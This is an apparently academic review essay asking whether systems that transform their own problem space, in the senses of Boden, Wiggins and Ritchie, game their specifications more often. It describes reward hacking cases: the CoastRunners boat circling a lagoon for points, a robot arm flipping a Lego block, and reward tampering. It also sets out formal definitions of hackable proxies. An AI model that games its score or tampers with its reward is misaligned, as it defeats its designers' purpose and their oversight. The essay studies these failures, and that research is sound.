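# Transformational search and unforeseen solutions as a source of specification failures

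## Problem spaces, specifications and unforeseen solutions

Researchers in artificial intelligence often describe problem solving as a search in which a system generates candidate solutions and tests them until one passes. Some systems search a fixed set of candidates, while others can also alter the set by changing the rules, concepts or language they use to pose the problem. Either kind may return a solution that passes the test but defeats its purpose. One hypothesis is that the ability to alter the set makes such failures more likely, because it lets a system reach solutions that the test's designer never considered.

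### Searching a problem space and changing one

The idea of a problem space comes from the psychology of thinking. Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving*, a summary of their theory as of 1970, distinguishes the task environment from the problem space. The task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it. The problem space is the way a particular solver represents the problem in order to work on it. According to VanLehn's *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (1988), a problem space contains an initial state, operators that turn one state into another, a test for recognising a solution, and a language for describing states.

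VanLehn's example is a river puzzle. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds must cross in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A nine-year-old girl, whom VanLehn calls Cathy, solved it by keeping track of which bank each man and the boat were on. She considered only trips with a load that the boat could carry. Each man and the boat could be on either bank, so her whole problem space contained at most sixteen situations. She ignored the river's current and assumed that nobody could swim, although the instructions did not mention swimming. A solver who allowed swimming would have had a different problem space and a much easier puzzle, but the puzzle's setter would probably have called the solution a cheat.

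Search inside a fixed space can be very clever. Simon and Newell gave people the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The other nine letters allow 362,880 assignments, far too many to try by hand, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They start with the columns where they already know most of the digits and use arithmetic to work out the rest. They are still searching the space of assignments, but they have found a good path through it.

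In the mutilated chessboard problem, two diagonally opposite corners are cut from a board of 64 squares, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. One can lay dominoes one at a time, backing up whenever a square becomes impossible to cover, until every arrangement has failed. One can also use the colours of the squares to prove that a covering is impossible, without trying any arrangement. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

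McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that programs for finding proofs would have great difficulty with the mutilated chessboard, because the usual counting argument is hard to translate into the predicate calculus, a standard language of formal logic. Later work supports the conjecture for one large family of programs. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere studied the puzzle as a problem for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The formula has one variable for each place where a domino could lie, requires that exactly one domino cover each square, and does not include the squares' colours. Many solvers rely on a rule of inference called resolution, and every resolution proof that the board has no covering must grow exponentially with the size of the board.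 At the 2018 SAT Competition, no solver settled the boards with sides of 19 and 20 squares within the 5,000-second limit.

Adding the colours to the formula helps only a solver whose rules can use them. Heule and colleagues point out that resolution proofs stay just as long, whereas cutting-plane reasoning, a method that can add up constraints, then makes the problem easy. They also found a short argument that doesn't use colour. If two horizontal dominoes lie one directly above the other, two vertical dominoes would cover the same four squares, so a solver can discard every arrangement with such a horizontal pair and still find a covering if one exists. Resolution does not permit this step, but a stronger proof system does, and with it they proved that mutilated boards of up to 50 by 50 have no covering. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) uses a proof format that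 permits variables absent from the original formula. With these extra variables, even resolution has short proofs that the mutilated chessboard has no covering.

Exploratory search works inside a problem space whose rules stay fixed. Transformational search changes the rules, concepts or search method that define the space, which brings other solutions within reach. The two terms come from theories of creativity by Margaret Boden and Geraint Wiggins. The boundary between the two kinds of search depends partly on the starting point. In a proof system that allows new variables, introducing one is an ordinary move, and an observer who takes that system as given will see only exploration. It also matters who makes the change. In the work of Heule and colleagues, researchers had already devised the stronger rules of proof. One of the team's programs then generated proofs under those rules, and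 Heule and colleagues spotted the useful pattern in them.

People sometimes change a problem space unaided. VanLehn describes a classic experiment in which subjects had to build a candle-holder on a wall from assorted materials, including a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, and subjects find it only when they stop seeing the box as just a container. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* (2023) treats representational change theory, one account of such cases, as an extension of Newell and Simon's account. In this theory, prior knowledge leads solvers to impose constraints on themselves. How people arrive at a new space is harder to explain, and Simon and Newell admitted to having only "fragmentary and conjectural answers".

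### Specifications and specification gaming

A solver needs a specification as well as a problem space. The specification is everything that in practice determines what counts as success: the score or tests, the environment and the stated constraints. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also treats specification broadly, including the choice of training environment. It defines specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Specification failure is a more general term for any solution that satisfies the specification but does not do what the specification's author wanted, whatever kind of system produced it.

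OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it circled, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 percent more than human players, without finishing the race.

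The human players had the same course and the same lagoon, but OpenAI notes that the vast majority of people would try to complete the race. Capacity is what a system is able to do, and propensity is how often it does it when it could. We don't know whether the players had noticed the lagoon, so their lower scores may reflect lower capacity or lower propensity. The same ambiguity applies to any comparison of two AI systems that counts only how often each one games its specification.

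An unexpected solution can be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues compare the gaming cases with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They place both kinds of surprise on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. The difference depends on whether the specification captured the designer's purpose, and surprise alone is a poor guide to that.

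### The designer's space and the system's space

Whenever one party writes a specification and another searches for solutions, there are two problem spaces. The designer's space holds the solutions the designer had in mind or took for granted when writing the specification. The system's space holds the solutions the system can represent and reach with its current rules, actions and language. The loop in the lagoon was in the system's space but not in the designer's.

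Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), puts this almost formally. Let U be the quantity that the system maximises and V the designer's own standard of what is good. The designer surveys the options that come to mind and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected U. It also does well by V, so building a system that maximises U looks like a good idea. But the system searches a different set of options. That set contains π₁, and it also contains an attainable option π₀ that the designer did not consider, for which

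E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁].

In CoastRunners, π₁ is racing to the finish and π₀ is circling the lagoon. A specification failure of this kind occurs only when every part of the definition holds. An overlooked option does no harm if the system cannot reach it or if it scores below π₁. If it scores higher and also serves V, the designer gets a good solution they did not foresee.

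Arbital's companion article, *Missing the weird alternative*, suggests that designers overlook such options because people who imagine how a goal might be met look for ways they would like themselves. Its main example is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2009 proposal that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing sensory data. Schmidhuber expected such a system to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the system would gain more by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, which would suddenly make the stream enormously compressible. Nobody built the AI or the device, so the exchange is evidence of how people imagine solutions but provides little evidence of how machines behave.

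A system can find a solution its designer did not think of without changing the terms of the problem, though the two are easy to confuse. The boat did not change those terms. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it gained a new control or a new way of representing the game. Training changed which of the available moves it chose, and the loop was available from the start. In the chessboard puzzle, by contrast, a solver that brings in colours has changed its problem space, yet its answer is correct and is the one the puzzle's setter had in mind.

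The hypothesis requires a system that starts without the means to reach some option, changes its own rules or language so that it can reach it, and then adopts the option because it scores well, against the designer's purpose. One plausible reason to expect this comes from a related danger that Arbital calls a "context disaster". In that case, a system's options do not include π₀ during development but do after a gain in capability, so tests during development would reveal nothing wrong. A system that can change its own space might expand its options in this way by itself, after the designer has finished checking. But engineers could also expand them by giving the system a faster computer or a new tool, and then transformation by the system would have played no part.

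### A prediction and its rivals

An experimenter could test this hypothesis by comparing two systems with the same task, specification and budget of attempts. The first can alter the rules, concepts or search method that define its space. The second searches a fixed space that contains, from the start, every solution the first eventually becomes able to reach. If transformation matters in itself, the first system should produce specification failures more often. The prediction is wrong if the two fail equally often, or if the first fails less often because its new concepts lead it to the intended solution. The comparison should use the share of solutions that fail, since a system that solves twice as many problems can produce more failures in total even if a smaller share of its solutions are bad.

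Real comparisons are seldom this clean. A system that can change its space will often also have a larger one, search it harder and come from a different course of training. At least five predictors are therefore in competition, and each would leave a different pattern in the evidence:

- If transformation as such is the cause, failures should rise when a system gains the power to change its own space, and should stay above those of a fixed system with the same final space and the same number of attempts.
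- If the size of the space is the cause, failures should rise with the range of solutions that a system can express, whether the system or its engineers did the enlarging.
- If optimisation pressure is the cause, failures should rise with the number of candidates, training steps or amount of reasoning that a system spends on a higher score, even in a space that never changes.
- If a disposition acquired in training is the cause, systems of equal ability, with equal spaces and equal effort, should game at different rates according to what their training rewarded.
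- If the looseness of the specification is the cause, failures should fall for every kind of system when the author tightens the tests, and the differences between systems should shrink.

A single case rarely shows which of these explanations is right. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. The specification was plainly loose, because the designers had not required the top face to be above the bottom one. But Krakovna and colleagues also observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, where a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. On that view, optimisation pressure also helped produce the flipped block. Some gap between specification and purpose must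 exist before any system can fall into it, so a loose specification is not really an alternative to the other four explanations. The open question is how much each of them adds once the gap is there.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these predictors. Theories of creativity define what it means to change a problem space. Formal arguments, including those based on Goodhart's law about measures that become targets, can establish the conditions under which a new option breaks a specification, but not how often this happens. In program synthesis and program repair, experimenters can expand the language in which a system writes its solutions while keeping the tests fixed. There are also developers' reports on programs that rewrite their own search procedures. Collections of cases show what can happen, but their compilers do not count the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Experiments on learning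 agents and language models can vary pressure, training and task wording one at a time. Researchers can also compare models' skill at reframing problems with their rates of gaming, if they first separate that skill from general capability.

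## Computational creativity theory on changing a problem space

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden introduced the distinction between exploring a space and transforming it. Researchers in computational creativity, the branch of AI that studies creative behaviour in machines, have been trying to make the distinction exact ever since.

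Boden's theory is based on the idea of a conceptual space, which is a structured style of thinking that permits some ideas and excludes others. Tonal harmony and branches of chemistry are examples. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or an analogy does. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas inside a conceptual space. In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), Boden says that these ideas can be unexpected, but that anyone who knows the style sees at once that they follow its rules. Transformational creativity changes one or more dimensions of the space, so that a thinker can produce structures that were impossible before. Boden's standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as chains.

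In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden writes that a thinker may "gently" tweak the limits of a style or change them so decisively that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. She gives no test for when a tweak becomes a transformation. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), Wiggins complains that her writings leave unclear what defines a conceptual space, and therefore how exploring it differs from transforming it. He tries to clarify both with his framework.

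Wiggins also treats surprise as a property of whoever receives a result, not of the system that produced it. On this view, when a specification fails, the designer's surprise is good evidence that the solution lay outside the designer's space, but it is no evidence that the system changed its own space.

### Wiggins's framework

Wiggins begins with a universe, U, that contains every possible concept. (Arbital's U, by contrast, was a quantity to maximise.) A concept can be complete or partial, such as half a melody, and U also includes an empty concept from which a search can start. He needs U because a transformation can only make new concepts reachable if some lie outside the current conceptual space. If that space already contained everything, exploration could reach any idea without a transformation.

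Three sets of rules then operate on U:

- R defines the conceptual space. Write R(U) for the concepts in U that satisfy R.
- T is the traversal strategy. It takes a list of the concepts found so far and produces the next list, and it can combine or compare several concepts on the way.
- E is the evaluation. Write E(U) for the concepts in U that it counts as valuable.

McGonagall, a program that writes poems, illustrates the division. As Ritchie describes it in *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012), the program's grammar serves as R, since it determines whether a text is well formed. A genetic algorithm serves as T, generating new texts from earlier ones. Scores for rhythm and for closeness to a given message make up E.

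Separating R from T makes a distinction that Boden had not drawn. An expert organist and a beginning student may both accept the rules of Bach's chorale harmony, but only the organist can harmonise a melody convincingly at first sight. They share R but differ in T, so an idea can lie inside the conceptual space and still be out of a particular creator's reach. There are therefore two ways to transform a search. An R-transformation changes which ideas are admissible, and a T-transformation changes how the creator looks for them. Wiggins thinks of T as belonging to the individual and R as something a community largely agrees on, so a valued change to R resembles a paradigm shift.

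Boden considers transformation the deepest kind of creativity, but Wiggins finds little support for this in the products of creativity. One creator might find a very obscure idea without changing R or T. Another might change R and admit exactly one new idea. A third might change T and reach an idea that R had always allowed. Wiggins observes that in many cases an outsider probably could not tell these events apart.

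Wiggins does find a difference in the process. R and T are expressions in some language, and a system can search the expressions of that language just as it searches the concepts in U. This search has its own rules about which rule sets are well formed, its own traversal strategy and its own evaluation. Transformational creativity is therefore exploratory search at what Wiggins calls the meta-level. At a minimum, the change has value if the new rules let in at least one new concept that passes the old E. Kekulé's ring fits this description because the range of admissible structures changed, but structures were still judged by whether they explained the chemical data.

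The same arrangement is dangerous for a specification because the space changes while the standard for judging its products stays fixed. If that standard is a faulty proxy (a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants), the meta-level search has the same fault. A rule change that opens up only a loophole would meet Wiggins's condition for a valued transformation as fully as Kekulé's did.

Wiggins adds that a creator can explore alternative rules only if it is in some sense aware of the rules it already uses. He classes a lucky accident as "serendipitous" creativity and excludes it from transformation. Many learning systems would not meet this requirement, because training adjusts their behaviour without giving them a description of their own rules to work on.

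### Aberration and uninspiration

Boden seems to assume that creators either stay inside their conceptual space or alter it deliberately. Wiggins allows for a search that strays. Let reach(T) be everything that the traversal strategy can eventually produce from the empty concept. Aberration occurs when the set

B = reach(T) \ R(U)

is not empty, that is, when the search can produce concepts that R excludes. Wiggins picked a disapproving word on purpose, because artists who depart from an accepted style often meet hostility.

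Wiggins classifies aberrations by applying E to B. In perfect aberration, every concept in B is valuable under E, and he recommends widening R to include them all. In productive aberration, only some are valuable, so the system should widen R just enough to admit those and adjust T so that it stops producing the others. In pointless aberration, none are valuable, and only T needs correcting.

A system can also fail to find anything of value, which Wiggins calls uninspiration. In hopeless uninspiration, E(U) is empty, so no search can succeed and the designer has to step in. In conceptual uninspiration, E(R(U)) is empty, so valuable concepts may exist, but none lies inside the conceptual space. The system must then change R, change E or search outside that space. In generative uninspiration, E(reach(T)) is empty, so the search never reaches anything valuable and may be looking in the wrong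 place. The usual remedy is a new T, although a new R may also help.

### The Lego-stacking case

Wiggins's terms can be applied to the robot arm that flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it on a blue one. The designers' R allows arrangements in which the red block sits upright on the blue one, E is the height of the red block's bottom face, and T is whatever behaviour the arm has learned so far. The flipped block lies outside R, but the arm can reach it and it scores well on E, so it is a valued aberration relative to the designers' R.

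According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The designers took both conditions for granted when they pictured a solution, so on this reading the conditions belonged to their R. Their mistake was leaving the conditions out of E, which they used to train the arm.

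This reading fits poorly with Wiggins's remedies. He would have the system widen R to admit valued aberrations, so flipping a block would become an accepted way of stacking it. That is the right response to a benzene ring or a new musical style, but not to a specification failure, because his framework uses E to determine value and in a specification failure E itself is wrong. To describe the failure, we have to add a set that his framework lacks. Let D(U) be the outcomes the designer actually wants. A specification failure is then a solution that the system produces and that belongs to E(U) but not to D(U).

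Once D is defined, aberration and failure can each occur without the other. AlphaGo's Move 37 departed from expert habits, so it was an aberration if R stands for the accepted style of play, but not if R stands for the legal moves of Go. In either case it was not a failure, because it helped to win the game. A failure can also occur inside R. Suppose the arm had set the red block on the blue one so precariously that the pile collapsed as soon as the scoring stopped. The designers would have recognised the arrangement as stacking and the score would have been high, but they still would not have had what they wanted.

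The analysis also depends on whose R is meant. The designers pictured an upright block, but the arm's reward never required one, and nothing in the case suggests that the arm's movements were limited to keeping the block upright. The flipped position was available to the arm from the start and was easier to reach than a proper stack. Calling the flip an aberration places it outside the designers' space but leaves open whether the system's space ever changed.

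### When does one system count as a transformation of another?

Ritchie admires Wiggins's framework but finds a central gap in it. The meta-level classifies candidate systems by whether they are recognised, valued and reachable. It does not pick out a particular new system or define what makes one system a transformation of another.

Ritchie describes a creative system by a set of possible concepts and three functions. N rates how acceptable a concept is, V rates how valuable it is, and Q is the search method. These correspond to Wiggins's R, E and T, respectively. The meta-level searches through triples (N, V, Q). A new system is a revision of an old one if it differs from the old one and a meta-level search starting from the old one can reach it. It is a transformation if N has also changed. Ritchie notes that changing the status of one concept is enough to meet this definition, and he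 invites anyone who thinks of transformation as something radical to strengthen it. A change to Q alone is only a revision, though Wiggins would call it a T-transformation. Researchers who count transformational systems could therefore get different totals depending on whose definition they use.

Since the triples include V, Ritchie's meta-level can also revise the standard of success. Wiggins had left changes to E for future work. Such changes are a serious matter for specifications. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification, but an agent acting in the real world might be able to, for example by altering the computer that stores its reward. They call this problem reward tampering.

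Two of Ritchie's smaller additions would help an experimenter. One is the set of concepts that a search can reach in a given number of steps. The other is a distinction between judging a program by its internal ratings and by external ones, such as the opinions of human judges. Ritchie had earlier proposed measuring the share of a program's untypical outputs that are good. An experimenter could calculate this share twice, once with the program's own score and once with human judgements. If 80 percent of the untypical outputs scored well and the judges approved 30 percent, then at least half of those outputs scored well without the judges' approval.

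### The translation into Markov decision processes

The frameworks of Wiggins and Ritchie are very general, and most learning agents are formally described in a different way, using Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) translates Ritchie's version of the framework into these terms. It distinguishes N-transformation, which changes the acceptability function and with it the conceptual space, from Q-transformation, which changes the traversal strategy.

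They must choose what counts as a concept, and they list eleven candidates and work out three. If concepts are states, the conceptual space is the state space. The agent cannot alter its state space, so N-transformation is impossible. Aberration is also impossible, since no policy can take the agent outside the set of all states. Learning a new policy is a Q-transformation.

If concepts are single steps (a state, an action and the state that follows), acceptability becomes a probability. The conceptual space contains every step whose probability, under the current policy and environment, exceeds a threshold α. Any change of policy is a Q-transformation, and it is also an N-transformation if it moves some step's probability across the threshold. An aberration is a step that occurs even though its probability is at most α. The third translation treats whole sequences of steps in much the same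 way.

Suppose that the Lego arm's flip is a single step, that α is 0.01, and that training raises the flip's probability from 0.001 to 0.9. If concepts are states, the flipped block was always in the conceptual space, and training changed only the traversal strategy. If concepts are steps, the first flip was an aberration, and training then transformed the conceptual space to include it. Lahikainen and colleagues also discuss a 2016 translation by Colin and others, in which each policy is a concept. Under that translation, learning to flip the block is ordinary exploration among policies.

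The same training run can count as exploration, a change of search method or a change of conceptual space, even though the arm does the same thing in each case. The claim that transformational systems game their specifications more often therefore has no fixed meaning until researchers choose how to apply the theory's terms to the system, and they should choose before they look at the failures.

The step-based translation also changes the meaning of acceptability. For Wiggins it was a norm shared by a community, but here it measures what the agent is likely to do. Once flipping the block becomes a habit, it no longer counts as an aberration, although it is still a specification failure. The translation can therefore detect departures from the agent's own routine, but it does not represent the designer's expectations.

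Lahikainen and colleagues suggest an alternative that would suit the present question better. The conceptual space could be the agent's own model of the state space, which the agent can revise. In an N-transformation, the agent would then make a real change to how it represents its problem. They do not develop this version.

### Is transformation only a larger search?

One objection to treating transformation as distinct from search is that, if changing the rules is itself a search, one can describe the whole process as a single search through a larger space. Wiggins anticipates this objection and concedes that his analysis could be used to merge the conceptual space with the universe and drop transformation. Demke and Ventura, in *Overcoming Algorithmic Bias as a Measure of Computational Creativity* (2024), show exactly when the objection succeeds.

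Demke and Ventura compare two programs. Program A looks transformational. Its outer loop draws n random settings for a neural network, and each setting defines a different way of generating concepts. For each setting, an inner loop feeds the network m random inputs and keeps the best concept. The outer loop then keeps the setting whose best concept scores highest. Program B draws the same settings and inputs in one nested search and returns the best concept overall. The two programs generate identical concepts. Demke and Ventura call A "pseudo-transformational" because its meta-level only reuses the scores from the value function below it.

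Program B is the comparison system needed to test the hypothesis about specification failures. It searches a fixed space that contains everything A can reach, with the same number of attempts. Since the two programs generate the same concepts, they must also produce the same failures. The ability to change the search therefore has no effect of its own in systems like A. If such a system produces more failures than a smaller one, the difference must come from the size of the space or the amount of searching.

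The equivalence fails when the meta-level uses information that the value function lacks. Demke and Ventura give the complexity of a search strategy and the diversity of its results as examples. They argue that many reinforcement learning systems are pseudo-transformational because they only maximise average reward, but that some systems that also have intrinsic rewards for exploring may be truly transformational. It is unclear how this would affect the rate of specification failures. A preference for diverse results might lead a system towards loopholes that a plain search would miss, though a preference for strategies that people recognise might keep it away from them.

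Their own test of creativity does not settle the matter. A system passes if it first rates a fruitless strategy clearly above a fruitful one, later reverses that rating by a clear margin, and then finds something that its own function rates as highly valuable. A system that gave up trying to lift the red block and came to prefer flipping it could pass.

#### A difference of degree

*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) takes another approach to the distinction. It describes DeLeNoX, a program that designs small spaceship pictures for arcade games. In its exploration phases, the program evolves pictures that differ from one another as much as possible under some measure of distance. In its transformation phases, it trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress the pictures into a few numbers, and builds a new measure of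 distance from those numbers. The next exploration phase uses the new measure, so it searches in a different direction.

The constraints never change. A ship must have no disconnected pixels and fill at least half the height and half the width of its frame. Every ship the program finds after a transformation was therefore possible before, but very unlikely. Liapis and colleagues conclude that the difference between exploration and transformation is "quantitative rather than qualitative", though they accept that some searches run into hard constraints that a creator must break.

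This weakens the hypothesis but does not refute it. A loophole that a search would find once in a trillion attempts is effectively absent, but if a new search method raises the chance to one in a hundred, the system will find it. Ritchie's notion of what a search can reach in a limited number of steps captures this difference. But the comparison must then consider both probabilities and search budgets, and a larger budget can also make a rare solution likely. Transformation becomes one of several ways to raise the odds of finding a loophole, and an experimenter has to show that it adds something to the others.

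#### Limited memory

Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026), go further and replace the rules of admissibility with a topology, which gives the probability that a creator will discover a particular idea, given what the creator has already found. On their account, Kekulé was unlikely to see a ring of carbon atoms because it was too unusual, not because it was invalid. A transformation changes the topology to bring distant ideas closer, and a creator searches for one when ordinary exploration gets stuck.

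Luke and Cronin justify transformation by pointing to human weaknesses. People have limited working memory, get stuck on solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best available, and have biases that blind them to promising directions. Luke and Cronin admit that the creative process may be of little use to AI if computers don't share these limits to nearly the same degree. They still see possible uses where a problem has many solutions that a search can get stuck on, or where the standard of value keeps changing.

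The mutilated chessboard suggests that computers also need to change the problem space, since resolution proofs grow exponentially and exceed even a large memory. A large enough space does contain a short proof written with new variables, as the "larger search" objection holds, but this is no reason to think that a system restricted to the old language would ever produce it.

### Definitions from learning and from dependence

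Two recent theories approach transformation without building on a traversal strategy. Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, start from formal learning theory, which studies what a learner can infer from an endless stream of examples. Their learner M takes a finite sequence of examples, σ, and outputs a program M(σ) that defines a set. That set is the learner's current guess at the concept behind the examples. A further example *a* is transformative for this learner if

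M(σ followed by *a*) ≠ M(σ),

and it is novel if it does not already occur in σ.

They prove that novelty is neither sufficient nor necessary for transformation. It is not sufficient because a learner that always gives the same answer will not change it after a new example. It is not necessary because a learner whose answer depends only on how many examples it has seen will change its answer even when an example is repeated. Novelty becomes necessary for learners whose answers depend only on which examples they have seen, regardless of order or repetition, because a repeated example leaves the input unchanged and so cannot change the output.

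These simple theorems show that an unfamiliar solution and a change in the system's concepts can each occur without the other. The definition also has a weakness as a measure, because it compares programs without considering whether they define the same set. A learner would count as transformed if it only added a new note of its confidence to its program. A count of transformations could therefore include many that don't let the system reach any new solution. Espírito Santo and colleagues leave a definition based on the sets for later work.

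Their running example is more directly relevant to specifications. A customer tries to teach a record shop assistant an invented genre called "grey music" by naming songs that belong to it. She cannot observe his concept of the genre directly, and no finite number of songs he suggests can prove to her that he has grasped it exactly. Similarly, a designer who knows a system only through its outputs may find every output so far acceptable even though the system's concept of the task differs from the designer's in cases that have not yet come up.

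The other theory concerns science. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) represent a conceptual space as a graph of constraints, with an arrow from each constraint to every constraint it presupposes. Axioms presuppose nothing. A constraint's transformative potential is the number of other constraints that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

"Transformational Creativity in Science: A Graphical Theory" proves that the constraint with the greatest potential, meaning the most dependents, is always an axiom. If a rule presupposes another constraint, that constraint has all of the rule's dependents plus the rule itself. Tracing presuppositions back therefore leads to constraints with more and more dependents, and it must end at an axiom because the graph is finite and has no loops. In the paper's example from physics, replacing the axioms of absolute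 space and time forces a change in the formula for momentum, from *mv* to *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The theorem suggests that anyone checking a specification should look first at the assumptions on which most of the others rest. The Lego designers' score measured stacking only if the red block stayed upright. Transformative potential counts the rules that a change might affect, but it does not indicate whether the new space will contain better or worse solutions, or how likely a system is to make the change. The theorem also does not rank every axiom above every rule, since an axiom with few dependents can matter less than a rule with many. Schapiro and colleagues think their model best suits formal fields such as mathematics and computer science.

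They also check it against five operations that Ritchie (2006), in *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, requires any conceptual space to support: locating an item in the space, comparing two items for similarity, inferring a space from examples, generating a new item, and revising the space to admit a new item. Designers who want to know whether a system has moved outside their own space would need at least the first and last. For most practical tasks, nobody has written down the designer's space in a form that supports either operation.

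### What the theory predicts about specifications

Wiggins insists that E must be independent of R. The things that E values may extend far beyond the conceptual space, and creators may see few of them because R and T limit their search to other regions. In art, this unseen region contains good work that nobody has made yet. For a specification, it may also contain solutions that score well but do not serve the designer's purpose. In the notation introduced for the Lego arm, these solutions are the members of E(U) that lie outside D(U).

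If the score agrees with the designer's purpose for every solution that a system could reach after changing its problem space, the change cannot cause a specification failure. If they disagree for some of those solutions, the share of failures rises when the high-scoring solutions that the system adopts after the change are bad more often than the ones it adopted before, and falls when they are bad less often. The theory gives no general reason to expect one result over the other.

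Wiggins treats uninspiration, in which a search finds nothing of value where it looks, as a reason to change R or T. A system driven by its score would then be most likely to leave the designer's space when that space contains no high-scoring solution, or none that the system can find. Failures should therefore cluster on tasks that are impossible or very hard to do as intended. An experimenter could test this by keeping the score the same and making the intended solution easier. The Lego case is consistent with the idea, since picking up a block and placing it is harder than turning it over, but one case cannot establish it.

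Wiggins calls it an open question how a system should modify R when its conceptual space contains nothing of value, so the framework cannot predict which changes a system will make. It has no separate term for what the designer wants. It also assumes that E applies to every concept in U, but a score defined in one vocabulary may have no clear value for things described in another. Alignment researchers call this difficulty an ontological crisis. If Wiggins is right that outsiders often cannot distinguish a changed R from a changed T or a lucky find, a list of strange solutions will not show how the systems arrived at them. To find out, an experimenter has to control the language in which a system writes its solutions, or record every change the system makes to that language.

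## Formal arguments on how new options break a specification

Formal work on reward hacking includes a term for what the designer wants, which Wiggins's framework lacks. It compares the score with the designer's standard across a set of options to establish when the two must disagree. Most of these results do not account for how the system got its options, which makes it easier to see what a change of problem space could add.

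### When a proxy is safe for a set of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a hackable proxy. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that an agent can expect from policy π, and J₂(π) the proxy reward. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

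If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy is of little interest if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or equivalent, meaning it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Adding a policy can therefore make a safe proxy hackable, but it can't fix a proxy that is already hackable. In the invented example below, a household robot is scored on the grams of dust it collects, while its owner wants a clean house.

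| Policy | Proxy: grams of dust collected | True reward: owner's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Clean one room | 10 | 1 |
| Clean two rooms | 20 | 2 |
| Clean three rooms | 30 | 3 |
| Possible addition: clean under the furniture too | 40 | 4 |
| Possible addition: tip the dust out and collect it again | 90 | 0 |
| Possible addition: seal the window that lets the dust in | 0 | 5 |

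The proxy is safe on the first four policies, and it stays safe if the robot learns to clean under the furniture. It becomes hackable if the robot learns to tip out the dust, and a robot that maximises its score will do that. Adding the option to seal the window also makes the proxy hackable, because the owner prefers sealing the window to cleaning one room, but sealing it does not score higher. A robot that maximises its score would never seal the window, though, so the owner only misses an improvement.

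Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their definition. Complicated behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is not very worrying, since a search for proxy reward is unlikely to find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and others. That definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward, and a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some reference policy. If the reference policy is to clean one room, only tipping out the dust could make the proxy hackable. This definition is closer to specification failure as defined here, since the system has to adopt the bad option.

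Whether a proxy can be safe without being equivalent to the true reward depends on the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that no such proxy exists, apart from trivial ones, if the set contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy along with every slight variation in its action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies, whose choices depend only on the current state, contains an open set. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also contain open sets.

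If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is safe but not equivalent to it, subject to a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition. The proof requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less.

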